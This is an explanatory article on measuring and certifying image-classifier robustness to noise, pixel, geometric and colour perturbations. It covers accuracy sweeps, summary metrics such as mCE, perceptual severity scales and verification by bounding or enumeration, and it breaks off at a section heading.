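# Testing and certifying image classifiers against noise, pixel, geometric and colour changes

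## What does it mean to split robustness into noise, pixel, geometric and colour families?

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as "cat", "lorry" or the digit 7. Its robustness is its ability to keep assigning the right class when the picture changes but its subject does not. For example, a sensor may add grain, a pixel may fail, someone may tilt the camera, or the lamp may be yellow. These changes have little in common mathematically, and a classifier can withstand one but fail on another, so a single robustness score can hide which changes it fails on. Researchers therefore often sort image changes into families and measure robustness to each family separately. A family is the set of changes that one kind of operation produces, such as all rotations or all additions of noise.

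### Images, classifiers and perturbations

A computer stores a colour image as an array of numbers. An image 32 pixels wide and 32 pixels high has 1,024 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value. The image x is then a list of 3,072 whole numbers from 0 to 255 (many papers rescale them to run from 0 to 1). The classifier is a function f that turns these numbers into one score per class, and its prediction is the class with the highest score.

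A perturbation is an operation T that takes the image x and a parameter θ and returns a changed image, x′ = T(x, θ). The parameter determines what the change is and how strong it is. For a rotation, θ is an angle, and for noise it is an array of numbers to add to the image. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning*, use this notation to define a classifier as "locally safe" at an image if its output passes a stated check for every θ in a stated set. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2017), in *The Robustness of Deep Networks*, instead look for the smallest θ that changes the predicted class. Both approaches need a measure of the perturbation's strength, called its magnitude, and the unit of magnitude depends on the family.

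### The four formulas

**Noise** adds a separate number to every value of x, giving x′ = x + δ, where δ is an array of the same shape as x. Most commonly, each entry of δ is drawn independently from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, and σ is the magnitude. The grain in a photograph taken in a dim room is an everyday example.

**Pixel changes** give at most k pixels arbitrary new values and leave the rest of the image unchanged: x′(p) = x(p) for every pixel p outside some set S of at most k pixels. The magnitude is k. Defective sensor elements are the obvious cause. Camera software normally hides these defects, and *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (Becker, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) includes the failure of that correction in its list of camera faults.

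**Geometric changes** move pixels, as when the camera is tilted. The magnitude is an angle, a shift in pixels or a scale factor. A rotation by the angle θ about the centre sends the point (i, j) to (i cos θ − j sin θ, i sin θ + j cos θ). The new coordinates are rarely whole numbers, so the software has to resample, either by taking the nearest pixel or by mixing several neighbours. Any geometric change A gives the image x′(p) = x(A⁻¹p), where A⁻¹p is the point in the original image that the new pixel p came from.

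**Colour changes** apply the same function g to every pixel, regardless of position: x′(p) = g(x(p), θ). In the formulas of Pei and colleagues, brightness adds the constant θ to each value and contrast multiplies each value by θ. A hue shift moves every pixel's colour the same distance round the colour wheel. A warm lamp or a white-balance fault in the camera has this kind of effect. The names overlap, because multiplying every value also brightens the picture, and papers define brightness differently. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) defines it as an addition but draws the amount from between 0.3 and 1.7, which looks like a range for a multiplier.

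### Norm balls and their limits

The noise formula also needs a rule for which arrays δ to allow. The rule can be a probability distribution over δ or a limit on its size. The set of all images within a given distance of the original is called a norm ball. Three distances are common. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single value. The ℓ2, or Euclidean, distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ℓ0 distance is the number of pixels that differ, regardless of how much, so the pixel family is an ℓ0 ball of radius k.

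The size of a change depends heavily on the choice of distance. Brightening all 3,072 values by 8 levels out of 255 gives an ℓ2 (Euclidean) distance of 8 × √3,072, or about 443. Turning one black pixel white gives 255 × √3, or about 442, so the two changes are almost the same size by this measure. But the brightening has an ℓ∞ distance of 8 and changes 1,024 pixels, while turning the pixel white has an ℓ∞ distance of 255 and changes only one.

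Geometric changes fit none of the three distances well. If a picture of black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, is shifted sideways by one pixel, every value changes by the full 255, but a person would hardly notice. The usual solution, which Wang, Ai and colleagues (2024) describe in *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition*, is to limit the parameter of the change rather than the distance, for example by considering all rotations of up to 5 degrees.

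### How large each family is

The main practical reason to keep the families apart is that they differ greatly in size. Noise on a 32×32 colour image has 3,072 free numbers, while a rotation or a hue shift has only one. A k-pixel change has 3k free colour values, but it also requires choosing which pixels to change. There are 1,024 ways to choose one pixel, 523,776 to choose two and about 9.3 trillion to choose five.

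A computer can try every uniform brightness shift, because pixel values are whole numbers and the shift therefore has at most 511 distinct settings (from −255 to 255), as Pei and colleagues point out. A single-pixel change has about 17 billion possibilities, since each of the 1,024 positions can take any of 16.8 million colours. If every value may move independently by up to 8 levels in either direction, there are up to 17^3,072 possible images, a number with nearly 3,800 digits. Sampling can cover only a negligible fraction of these, so a tester who wants the worst case in the noise family needs guidance about where to look, such as the gradient, which gives the direction in which a small change lowers the correct class's score fastest.

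For proofs, the number of dimensions is only a partial guide to difficulty. An ℓ∞ ball has 3,072 dimensions, but it is a box in which each value has its own interval, and a verifier (a program that tries to prove or refute that the prediction stays constant over a set of inputs) can work with intervals directly. The rotations of an image form a one-dimensional path, but the path bends, so a box drawn around it also contains a great many images that no rotation produces. Pixel changes form a separate piece for each choice of positions, and a proof has to cover all of them.

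### Random or worst-case, tested or proved

Average-case accuracy is the share of correct predictions when θ is drawn at random from a stated distribution over the family. Worst-case accuracy is the share of images that the classifier gets right at every allowed θ. If a classifier misreads each test image at 1% of angles, its average-case accuracy over rotations is 99% and its worst-case accuracy is zero. For noise, the gap between random and worst-case perturbations also grows with the number of values, d. If the boundary between two classes is flat, a step straight towards it reaches it soonest, whereas a step in a random direction has only about 1/√d of its length going towards it. Random noise must therefore be roughly √d times as long as the worst perturbation before it changes the prediction. Fawzi and colleagues report that theory supports this relation for both linear and non-linear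 classifiers. With 3,072 values, the factor is about 55, up to a constant. An adversary with only m random directions to search in can still close most of that gap, because the factor falls to √(d/m), which is about 10 for 30 directions out of 3,072.

The distinction between tests and certificates is separate from the split into families. A test applies particular perturbations and checks the predictions. One wrong prediction is enough to show that the classifier is not robust over that set of perturbations. If all the predictions are right, an untried perturbation may still cause an error, so a search for the worst case gives only an upper bound on worst-case accuracy. A certificate proves that the predicted class stays the same for every perturbation in a stated set around one image. Certified accuracy, the share of images with both a correct prediction and a certificate, is therefore a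 lower bound. If certified accuracy is 60% and the best attack leaves 75% of the test images correctly classified, worst-case accuracy lies between the two, and the robustness of the remaining 15% is unknown. Wang and colleagues describe similar upper and lower bounds for the largest perturbation that an image can withstand, but their formula for the upper bound is too strong. It requires every perturbation larger than the smallest successful attack to change the prediction, although the attack demonstrates only one that does. A probabilistic certificate gives a weaker guarantee. It limits the share of randomly drawn perturbations that change the prediction, at a stated level of confidence, so rare failures remain possible.

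### When the true label survives

All of this assumes that the change leaves the correct label the same, which is often untrue. A 6 turned upside down is a 9, as *Bucketed PCA Neural Networks with Neurons Mirroring Signals* (2021) notes, so a digit reader that ignored rotation would be a worse digit reader. Some tolerance is desirable because people write at slightly different angles, but *A Generative Model of Symmetry Transformations* (2024) points out that the full range of ±180° goes too far. *Learning Equivariant Representations* (2020) tested photographs of house numbers rotated through all angles, where sixes and nines are usually indistinguishable, and repeated the experiments without those two digits. A conventional network's error was still 5.39% on the rotated images, compared with 2.09% on the upright ones, so confusion between 6 and 9 cannot explain that difference.

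In some tasks the label also depends on colour, since a hue shift can turn a red traffic light green. *Would you still call this Dax?* (2026) separates "low-level edits" such as noise, which leave an object's shape and structure alone, from edits that alter its shape, composition or identity. This is a sensible first division, but shape doesn't always determine the label, as the traffic light shows.

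For noise and pixel changes, the standard assumption is that a small enough norm ball contains only images with the original label. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, show that this assumption can fail badly on MNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of handwritten digits. They turned a 3 into a 5 by changing 20 pixels. They also took a classifier with a certified accuracy of 87% for ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.4 on the 0-to-1 scale, and altered digits by hand within that limit. The classifier agreed with human labellers on 12% of these images, no better than chance. A change of 0.4 can turn a black background dark grey and a white stroke a lighter grey, which is enough to suppress one stroke and sketch in another. The classifier's predictions stayed constant, as certified, but on most of these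 images they should have changed.

Choosing a better distance does not remove the difficulty either. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a distance that always puts images of the same class closer together than images of different classes is as hard as building a perfect classifier, because one could use that distance to classify any new image by its nearest labelled neighbour. In practice, the largest admissible magnitude is therefore a judgement about the task, and is best checked with people.

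### Other ways to divide the same changes

The split into these four families is a choice, and other work groups image changes differently. ImageNet-C, the collection of corrupted photographs that Hendrycks and Dietterich published in 2019, has groups for noise, blur, weather and digital effects. Pei and colleagues group changes by which pixels of the original each new pixel depends on. In a convolution it depends on a neighbourhood, in a point transformation on the pixel at the same place, and in a geometric transformation on a pixel somewhere else. Becker and colleagues label each degradation by the stage at which it arises (the environment, the sensor and optics, the image processing, or the transfer of data) and by its visual effect, and arrive at twelve groups.

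| Change | Four families | ImageNet-C | Pei and colleagues | Becker and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | noise | noise | outside the three groups | noise |
| Impulse noise | noise or pixel | noise | – | noise |
| Brightness | colour | weather | point | illumination |
| Contrast | colour | digital | point | sharpness and contrast |
| Elastic distortion | geometric | digital | – | geometry |
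| Rotation | geometric | – | geometric | geometry |
| Occlusion | pixel (one block) | – | geometric | occlusion |
| Blur | none | blur | convolution | blur |

The ImageNet-C groups are the hardest to defend mathematically. Brightness and contrast changes each apply a single function to every pixel, yet they are in different groups, and contrast shares its group with elastic distortion, which bends the picture. Recent work still uses these groups, including *Visual CoT Makes VLMs Smarter but More Fragile* (2025), which tests models that combine vision and language. Other recent papers group corruptions differently. *STRONG-VLA* (2026), on robot control, puts additive noise and colour jitter together as "photometric" and keeps geometry separate. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) has six families, and *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive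 Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry* (2026) uses an older set of images with twelve families.

The best division depends on the purpose. Becker and colleagues, who test theirs on object detectors, observe that defocus, motion blur and software smoothing can look alike but have different causes and grow in different ways. That distinction is useful to an engineer deciding which camera faults to guard against. A verifier needs only the set of images to cover, however they arose, so grouping changes by their formula suits verification. However, the four-way split leaves out blur and most weather effects.

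The families also overlap. Any change to an image x can be written as x + δ, where δ is the new image minus the old one, so the families differ in which changes they allow, and some changes belong to more than one. For example, impulse (salt-and-pepper) noise turns scattered pixels black or white. If each of the 1,024 pixels has a 1% chance of this, the result is also a pixel change affecting about ten pixels. It makes sense to treat it as noise when the pixels are picked at random and as a pixel change when an adversary picks them.

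A uniform brightness shift of 8 levels lies inside the ℓ∞ ball of radius 8, so a certificate for that ball also covers every brightness shift up to 8. A certificate for brightness shifts does not cover the ball, because the shifts form a single line through a box of 3,072 dimensions. At larger magnitudes, the ball is no longer a useful substitute for brightness shifts. The limit of 0.4 in the MNIST experiment is 102 levels out of 255. A ball of that radius contains images that people read as a different digit, whereas a handwritten 3 with 102 levels of brightness added throughout is still plainly a 3.

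## How is the loss of accuracy measured as a perturbation grows?

A classifier that is accurate at 10 degrees of rotation may fail at 15, so its accuracy at one magnitude is a poor predictor of its accuracy at others. Testers therefore run a magnitude sweep, testing the same classifier on the same images at increasing magnitudes. They plot accuracy against magnitude to get an accuracy curve. Several choices in the procedure affect the curve, and most published results reduce it to a single number.

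### Running a sweep

The tester first chooses a set of labelled images and uses the same set at every perturbation magnitude. Otherwise, part of the difference in accuracy between two magnitudes would come from using different images.

Testers must also decide where in the processing to apply the perturbation, because the same number means a different strength at different points. Before a photograph reaches the network, software usually shrinks it to a standard size, rescales its values to run from 0 to 1, and normalises them by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation. If normalisation divides by 0.25, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 added afterwards is equivalent to noise of only 0.025 on the 0-to-1 scale. If the software shrinks the picture by averaging blocks of four pixels, this halves the standard deviation of independent noise added beforehand. Perturbing the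 full-size photograph imitates a camera fault, but perturbing the resized image makes more sense for a comparison with certificates, which usually apply to the image at the size the network receives.

The tester then picks a grid of magnitudes. It should include zero, which gives the clean accuracy (the accuracy on unperturbed images) and helps catch coding errors. If a rotation of 0 degrees changes the accuracy, the rotation routine is altering the image in some other way. Above zero, the points should be closest together where accuracy falls fastest. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) uses three points per perturbation, such as rotations of 5, 15 and 30 degrees. These can show that accuracy collapses somewhere between 15 and 30 degrees, but not at which angle.

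When the perturbation is random, a fixed seed (the starting number for a random-number generator) gives every classifier the same random values. Saxena and colleagues compute a separate seed for each image, so the noise differs between images but is the same for every classifier.

Perturbed pixel values can fall outside the range from 0 to 1, and software then clips them to the nearer end, which weakens the perturbation. Gaussian noise can only darken a pure white pixel, so half of the draws have no effect on it, and a brightness shift of 0.1 moves a value of 0.95 by only 0.05. The horizontal axis shows the magnitude before clipping, so a picture with large white or black areas may change by much less than the plotted value.

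Finally, the classifier labels every perturbed image, and the tester plots the share of correct labels at each magnitude. The curve estimates average-case accuracy if the perturbations are drawn at random, and gives an upper estimate of worst-case accuracy if they come from an attack. Worst-case accuracy normally refers to all perturbations up to a given magnitude. A rotation limit of 20 degrees includes every rotation allowed by a limit of 10 degrees, so the true worst-case curve can never rise as the limit grows. However, an average-case curve can fall and then recover when each point is measured at one exact angle, such as 10 or 20 degrees.

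### Sampling error

Each point on the curve is an estimate with a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the accuracy and n is the number of images. A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors in each direction. For 80% accuracy on 1,000 images, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/1,000), or 1.26 percentage points, so the interval is about ±2.5 points. Halving the interval's width takes four times as many images.

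The margin of error for a single point is usually too wide for judging the difference between two points on one curve, because both points use the same images and most images keep the same result. Only the images whose result changes affect the difference. If b of the n images go from right to wrong and c go from wrong to right, accuracy falls by (b − c)/n, with a standard error of roughly √(b + c)/n. For example, if 30 images out of 1,000 become wrong and 10 become right, accuracy falls by 2 points, with a 95% margin of about ±1.2 points. The fall is probably real, even though the separate intervals for the two points overlap.

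Reporting b and c separately is useful because accuracy shows only the net effect. When Saxena and colleagues turned pictures upside down, their models went from right to wrong on 12.4% of questions and from wrong to right on 2.0%. Accuracy therefore fell by about 10 points, although more than 14% of the results changed.

### Reducing the curve to one number

A tester runs two hypothetical classifiers, A and B, each at three levels of noise and three levels of rotation. Their clean accuracies are 82% and 76%.

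| | A, noise | A, rotation | B, noise | B, rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at levels 1, 2, 3 (%) | 80, 60, 40 | 80, 78, 76 | 72, 70, 68 | 74, 68, 62 |
| Mean accuracy (%) | 60 | 78 | 70 | 68 |
| Mean loss relative to clean accuracy (%) | 27 | 5 | 8 | 11 |
| First drop (points) | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Slope (points per level) | −20 | −2 | −2 | −6 |
| Level at which accuracy reaches 65% | 1.75 | beyond 3 | beyond 3 | 2.5 |

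Averaged over both families, A and B each score 69%. But A is nearly unaffected by rotation and fails under heavy noise, while B is steady under noise and loses more accuracy under rotation. B is therefore the better choice for a dim warehouse with a fixed camera, which the overall mean doesn't show. The mean for a single family also depends on which perturbation levels are in the grid. Adding a fourth, very weak noise level would raise A's mean for noise even though A had not changed.

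Ishmam, Tashdeed and colleagues (2024), in *Visual Robustness Benchmark for Visual Question Answering (VQA)*, give formulas for several of these summaries. They tested systems that answer questions about pictures, but the formulas apply equally well to classifiers. Their relative accuracy drop is the clean accuracy minus the mean accuracy under corruption, divided by the clean accuracy. The model with the smallest relative drop may not have the highest mean accuracy. Of six models, LLaVA-13B had the highest mean accuracy under corruption, 72.5%, down from 79.8% on clean pictures. ViLT had the smallest relative drop, about 8%, but its mean accuracy under corruption was only 65.7%, down from 71.3%. LLaVA-13B still gave more correct answers on corrupted pictures, which is what most users would care about.

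A small relative loss can be a bad sign, because a classifier that answers "cat" to everything loses no accuracy under any perturbation. Saxena and colleagues found a similar problem with Qwen3-VL-4B, a small model that takes pictures and text. On a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, it scored 31.5% with the pictures and about 24% without them, and its average score rose slightly when they damaged the pictures. They therefore divide each loss by the model's visual gain, which is its accuracy with the pictures minus its accuracy without them. A result of 100% means that the damage removed all the benefit of seeing the pictures.

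The first drop is the accuracy lost at the weakest magnitude tested. In the table, it makes A look better than B under noise (2 points lost against 4), because A's accuracy collapses only at higher magnitudes. Ishmam and colleagues divide the rise in error by the clean error, which exaggerates small changes in accurate models. A rise from 2% to 4% error counts as 100%, while a rise from 20% to 30% counts as 50%.

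The slope of the best-fitting straight line describes the overall rate of loss, but it does not distinguish a sudden collapse from a steady decline. It also depends on how the levels are numbered, and they need not be evenly spaced in degrees or any other unit. The magnitude at which accuracy crosses a threshold is often the most practical summary, since an engineer can compare "65% at 22 degrees" with how far a camera is likely to tilt. However, it ignores the rest of the curve, and a curve that falls and recovers may cross the threshold more than once.

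Ishmam and colleagues combine five error measures into one score. They first rescale each measure so that its lowest value in the experiment becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1, so adding one very fragile model to the experiment can change every other model's score.

### ImageNet-C and the mean corruption error

The best-known standard sweep is ImageNet-C, from *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019). It applies 15 corruptions, including Gaussian noise, motion blur, fog and contrast changes, at five severities each to photographs from ImageNet, a large collection in 1,000 classes. With 50,000 photographs, this makes 3.75 million images (Orhan and Lake, 2019, *Improving the robustness of ImageNet classifiers using elements of human visual cognition*). The images are lightly compressed JPEG files, so a photograph with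 added noise also has slight compression damage.

Some corruptions are harder than others, and Hendrycks and Dietterich adjust for this by comparing each classifier with AlexNet, a network from 2012. Let E(s, c) be the classifier's error rate under corruption c at severity s. Its corruption error is

CE(c) = [E(1, c) + E(2, c) + … + E(5, c)] / [E_AlexNet(1, c) + E_AlexNet(2, c) + … + E_AlexNet(5, c)].

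The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of the 15 values of CE(c). AlexNet scores 100% by definition, and lower is better. ResNet-50, a standard network at the time, scored 76.7%, which means that it made on average about three-quarters as many errors as AlexNet, not that it misclassified 76.7% of the images.

Part of that advantage came from ResNet-50's lower error on clean photographs, 23.9% compared with AlexNet's 43.5%. A second measure, the relative mCE, adjusts for this by subtracting each network's clean error from its error on corrupted images, then dividing the classifier's result by AlexNet's. By this measure, the ResNet models of the period were slightly less robust than AlexNet. They made fewer errors on corrupted images, but lost more accuracy relative to their own performance on clean ones.

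Hendrycks and Dietterich write that "any baseline will do" as the reference. Any baseline puts the corruptions on a common scale, but the choice can decide which classifier wins, because each extra point of error counts for more in a family where the reference has a lower error. In the invented example, A's mean error is 40% under noise and 22% under rotation, and B's is 30% and 32%. Suppose the reference errs on 80% of noisy images and 40% of rotated ones. A then has corruption errors of 50% and 55%, and B has 37.5% and 80%, so A wins with a mean of 52.5% against 58.8%. If the reference instead errs on 40% of noisy images and 80% of rotated ones, B wins with a mean of 57.5% against 63.8%.

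For the same reason, mCE values computed with different reference models are not comparable. Saxena and colleagues use Gemma 3 in place of AlexNet on one of their two sets of questions, and their best model scores 62.9%. This score is not evidence that the model is more robust than ResNet-50 was in 2019, because the reference, the images and the task all differ.

### Comparing magnitudes across families

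The mCE treats severity 3 of one corruption like severity 3 of another, but these labels have no common unit. For example, 15 degrees of rotation can't be converted into an equivalent standard deviation of noise, such as 0.06. Even when two perturbations can be measured in the same unit, perturbations of equal size can reduce accuracy by different amounts. On a 32×32 colour image, a uniform brightness shift of 0.1 changes each of the 3,072 values by 0.1, so its ℓ2 (Euclidean) length is 0.1 × √3,072, or about 5.5. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 has nearly the same length, because the average squared change per value is also 0.1².

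Apart from clipping, the brightness shift leaves the difference between any two pixels unchanged, so every edge and texture remains. A network that first subtracts the image's mean value would give the same output with or without the shift. The noise, however, changes the difference between two neighbouring values by a random amount with a standard deviation of about 0.14, which is enough to hide a faint edge.

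The same perturbation can also affect two pictures in opposite ways. Brightening an already bright photograph makes its contents harder to see, while brightening a dark one may help. Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024) give this example in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* as a reason to measure severity by the visible damage to each picture.

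### Severity as visible damage

Shen and colleagues measure visual change with Visual Information Fidelity (VIF), a formula that compares an altered image with its original and estimates how much visual information survives. They define the visual change as max(0, 1 − VIF), which runs from 0 for an intact image to 1 for the loss of all visible information. To test a classifier, they corrupt images using randomly drawn parameter values, compute each image's visual change, and group the images by the amount of change. They then calculate the accuracy in each group, fit a smooth curve that never rises, and take the area under it, which is the average accuracy when every degree of visual change counts equally.

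On this scale, ImageNet-C has large gaps. Shen and colleagues divided the range from 0 to 1 into 40 bins and counted a bin as covered if it held at least 20 images. For the nine ImageNet-C corruptions they examined, coverage ranged from 33% (motion blur and glass blur) to 59% (brightness), while their own test sets covered 59% to 100%. ImageNet-C's Gaussian noise set has almost no images with a visual change below 0.5, so it mostly tests heavy damage. This gap affected the rankings, as one version of ResNet-50 beat another on ImageNet-C's Gaussian noise but lost to it over the full range.

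The common scale also allows models to be compared with people. On a crowdsourcing site, 7,718 participants saw pictures for 200 milliseconds each and chose among 16 categories. Shen and colleagues then calculated what share of the area under the human curve each model reaches. A model's lead over people in one part of the range does not offset a deficit in another. For example, if the human area is 0.8 and the area by which people lead the model is 0.2, the model scores 1 − 0.2/0.8, or 75%. No model reached 100% for accuracy under Gaussian noise, although the three best were more accurate than people once the visual change exceeded 0.85, where little of the picture remains visible. People would probably do better with more time to look at each picture.

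This is an improvement for perturbations that leave the objects in place, but the scale has two limits. First, as Shen and colleagues acknowledge, it applies only to pixel-level corruptions. VIF compares each part of the altered image with the same part of the original, so it can overstate the harm of a small shift or rotation, as the norm distances do. Their 14 corruptions are kinds of noise, blur, frost and colour change, and include no rotations or shifts. The method therefore cannot measure geometric changes on the same scale as the other families.

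Secondly, two types of noise that reduce people's accuracy equally can affect a network differently. People's accuracy curves for Gaussian noise and uniform noise (drawn evenly from a fixed interval) were statistically indistinguishable. The networks also treated the two alike at low levels, but above a visual change of 0.8 they did better under uniform noise. A perceptual scale can make comparisons between networks and people fairer, but each type of noise still needs to be tested separately across a range of levels.

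### When more severe is not harder

Saxena and colleagues provide recent evidence on how much severity labels can mislead. They tested models that answer multiple-choice questions about pictures. This task differs from classification, but the image-processing part of such a model is exposed to the same perturbations. Their benchmark has 42 corruptions at three severities each, plus seven on/off changes such as turning the picture upside down, which makes 133 settings. They used 869 questions from MMBench, where the answers depend heavily on the picture, and 532 from MMMU-Pro, where they depend more on reasoning.

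On MMBench, the weakest setting of glass blur, which imitates a view through frosted glass, lowered the accuracy of nine models by an average of 8.1 percentage points. Darkening the picture to a tenth of its brightness lowered it by 1.6 points, though another table in the paper gives 4 points for one family of models. The strongest JPEG compression reduced the accuracy of the three Qwen models by only 0.3 points. The strongest upsampling, which enlarges the picture by interpolation, was the most harmful setting for every model and lowered accuracy by between 26 and 34 points. Most of the weak settings lowered accuracy by a point or less, so a mean over all 133 settings would mainly reflect changes that do little harm.

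Saxena and colleagues conclude that visual severity predicts difficulty only weakly. This is convincing across different corruptions, and one should expect it when benchmark designers choose "low" and "high" separately for each. Within a single corruption, the evidence is more mixed. On MMBench, the number of cases in which a model lost more than 10 points rose from 2 at low severity to 9 at medium and 38 at high, out of 378 at each level. The rank correlation between severity and loss (1 would mean that loss always rises with severity) averaged 0.71 on MMBench but only 0.34 on MMMU-Pro.

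Saxena and colleagues also count how often the accuracy loss shrinks when severity rises from low to medium or from medium to high. This happened in 30.2% of cases on MMBench and 56.1% on MMMU-Pro. However, the count includes even the smallest decrease and doesn't allow for sampling error. If a corruption had no effect, its three losses would be in random order, and five of the six possible orders contain a decrease. Many losses on MMMU-Pro are close to zero. At low severity, models went from right to wrong on an average of 2.2% of questions and from wrong to right on 1.7%. With 532 questions, that is a net loss of about 0.4 points, with a margin of ±1.7. Saxena and colleagues argue that fixed seeds rule out sampling variance. Fixed seeds make the result repeatable, but a different set of questions could still change the order of the three losses.

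Glass blur is a stronger case. As severity rose, the average accuracy loss on MMBench fell from 7.0 to 5.6 to 4.1 points for the Qwen models and from 9.8 to 8.3 to 7.1 for the InternVL models. The loss also shrank for Gemma 3, as did the average loss over all nine models on MMMU-Pro, which has different questions, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The cause may be how severity is set. Glass blur usually swaps nearby pixels and then smooths the result, and the published settings vary only the amount of smoothing. If the swapping stays constant, heavier smoothing could remove some of the jagged edges that the swapping creates. Saxena and colleagues do not test this explanation.

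Whatever the cause, testing only the strongest glass blur would have underestimated the harm. Shen and colleagues' curve-fitting method would also have hidden the recovery in accuracy, because it does not allow a curve to rise. The measured points should therefore appear alongside any fitted curve.

### The limits of a single type of test

Even a complete set of accuracy curves for noise, pixel, geometric and colour changes would cover only images that have a correct label. Spratling (2025) argues in *A comprehensive assessment benchmark for rigorously evaluating deep learning image classifiers* that testers should also check whether a classifier rejects an image when it should. His benchmark uses five types of data: clean images, corrupted images, images altered by an attack, images of objects from classes absent from the training data, and unrecognisable images such as scrambled pixels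 or random blobs.

One accuracy measure covers all five types of data. The classifier rejects an image when its confidence is below a threshold. The tester sets this threshold so that the classifier accepts 95% of the clean images it classifies correctly. For a known class, accepting a correct prediction counts as a success, and so does rejecting a wrong one. For the last two types of data, only rejection counts as a success. Scores for known classes are therefore usually higher than ordinary accuracy. A standard network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, had an ordinary accuracy of 74.6% on corrupted images and scored 80.9% on this measure.

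Results on one type of test can reveal little about results on another. RobustBench is a public ranking of robust classifiers in which each list uses a single type of test. Spratling tested its top model for ℓ∞ attacks (which limit the change to each value) on CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes. The model scored 64% on attacked images, but it gave a class label to about 94% of the unrecognisable ones. Random blobs or scrambled pixels would usually be enough for an attacker who wanted a confident wrong answer. Among all the highly ranked models that Spratling tested, the best average over the five types was just over 77%.

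Spratling also reports that results are similar when the classifier must accept 99% of the correctly classified clean images. On CIFAR-10, the two best of five training methods keep their ranks, but the standard network drops from third to last. Its score on unrecognisable images falls from 63% to 27%, so the choice of threshold can change individual scores considerably.

Spratling argues more convincingly for using several types of test than for averaging their scores. PixMix, the best of those five methods, trains a network on pictures blended with complex patterns. It averaged 74%, but scored 99.7% on unrecognisable images and 5.6% on attacked ones. Spratling publishes the five scores separately, so this weakness is visible. However, the score for corrupted images combines noise, blur, weather and other changes at every severity into one figure, so classifiers as different as A and B could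 receive the same score.

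## How can a classifier be proved stable over a whole range of perturbations?

A magnitude sweep tests only selected magnitudes, and a proof must also cover those in between. For a few families of perturbations, a computer can check every distinct image they produce. For most others, a verifier has to calculate bounds on the class scores over the whole set of images at once. Where neither is feasible, random sampling can give a statistical guarantee.

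### The property to prove

Let y be the correct class of the image x, and let f_y and f_j be the classifier's scores for y and for some other class j. The margin of y over j at the perturbation θ is

m_j(θ) = f_y(T(x, θ)) − f_j(T(x, θ)).

The classifier is correct over a set Θ of perturbations if m_j(θ) > 0 for every other class j and every θ in Θ. With ten classes, there are nine margins to check. A verifier therefore computes the minimum of each margin over Θ, or at least a guaranteed lower bound on it.

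A verifier is sound if the property holds whenever the verifier reports a proof. It is complete if, given enough time and memory, it settles every case with either a proof or a counterexample (a θ at which some margin is zero or negative). An incomplete verifier leaves some robust images without a certificate, so certified accuracy is lower than the true worst-case accuracy but still a valid lower bound on it. An unsound verifier can report certified accuracy above the true worst-case accuracy, so its figure can't serve as a guarantee.

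Even a complete verifier runs under a time limit, and it can leave so many cases undecided that it is impossible to tell which of two classifiers is better. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report results for two networks trained on CIFAR-10 with certification in mind, one with wider layers than the other. The verifier α,β-CROWN had 1,000 seconds to check each of 10,000 test images against ℓ∞ changes of up to 2 levels out of 255.

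| | Narrower network | Wider network |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 83.54% | 85.37% |
| Certified accuracy | 66.04% | 60.28% |
| Unresolved after 1,000 seconds | 6.58% | 14.33% |
| Highest possible worst-case accuracy | 72.62% | 74.61% |

The last row adds the unresolved images to the certified ones, assuming the verifier refuted all the others. The narrower network leads by almost 6 points in certified accuracy. But the wider network's worst-case accuracy could be from 60.28% to 74.61%, so it may be the more robust one.

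An attack can lower the upper limit on robust accuracy, because each unresolved image on which it succeeds no longer counts towards it. Attacked accuracy cannot fall below certified accuracy unless the verifier has a bug or the two measurements used different images or perturbation sets.

### Trying every distinct image

The simplest proof is to run the classifier on every image the family of perturbations can produce, as with the 511 possible brightness shifts. VeriVis, a program Pei and colleagues built in 2017, extends this idea to twelve transformations, including rotation, blurring, contrast changes and erosion (which replaces each pixel with the darkest value nearby).

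If software rotates a digital image by giving each new pixel the value of the nearest original pixel, it can produce only finitely many different images, even though the angle can take infinitely many values. As the angle grows, the point from which a new pixel takes its value moves along an arc through the original picture, and the new pixel can change only when that point crosses a border between two original pixels. Between one crossing and the next, counting the crossings for all pixels, every angle gives the same image, so it is enough to test one of them. A square picture n pixels wide has n² pixels, and the number of borders each pixel's arc crosses grows at most in proportion to n, so the number of angles to test grows no faster than n³. For a picture of 299×299 pixels and rotations of up to 2 degrees either way, Pei and colleagues put the maximum at 95,496.

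At 1,000 images per second, this would take about a minute and a half for one photograph and more than a day for 1,000 photographs. A more complicated network increases the total only by taking longer to process each image. VeriVis also needs no access to the network's weights. Pei and colleagues ran it on fifteen systems, including five commercial image-recognition services that they could reach only over the internet.

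On average, VeriVis verified 31.7% of the test images. For classifiers, it checks that the top class for the changed image is among the top k classes for the original. A wrong prediction that stays the same passes this check, and if k is greater than 1, the prediction may change and still pass, so the 31.7% isn't a certified accuracy. The average also covers very different systems, including some that steer cars instead of classifying images.

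Enumeration becomes impractical when several parameters vary together. Combining the 95,496 rotations with 511 brightness shifts gives almost 49 million images for each photograph. For changes to a few pixels, covering designs (sets of pixel positions chosen so that one check covers many combinations) can reduce the number of checks.

### Putting the perturbation inside the network

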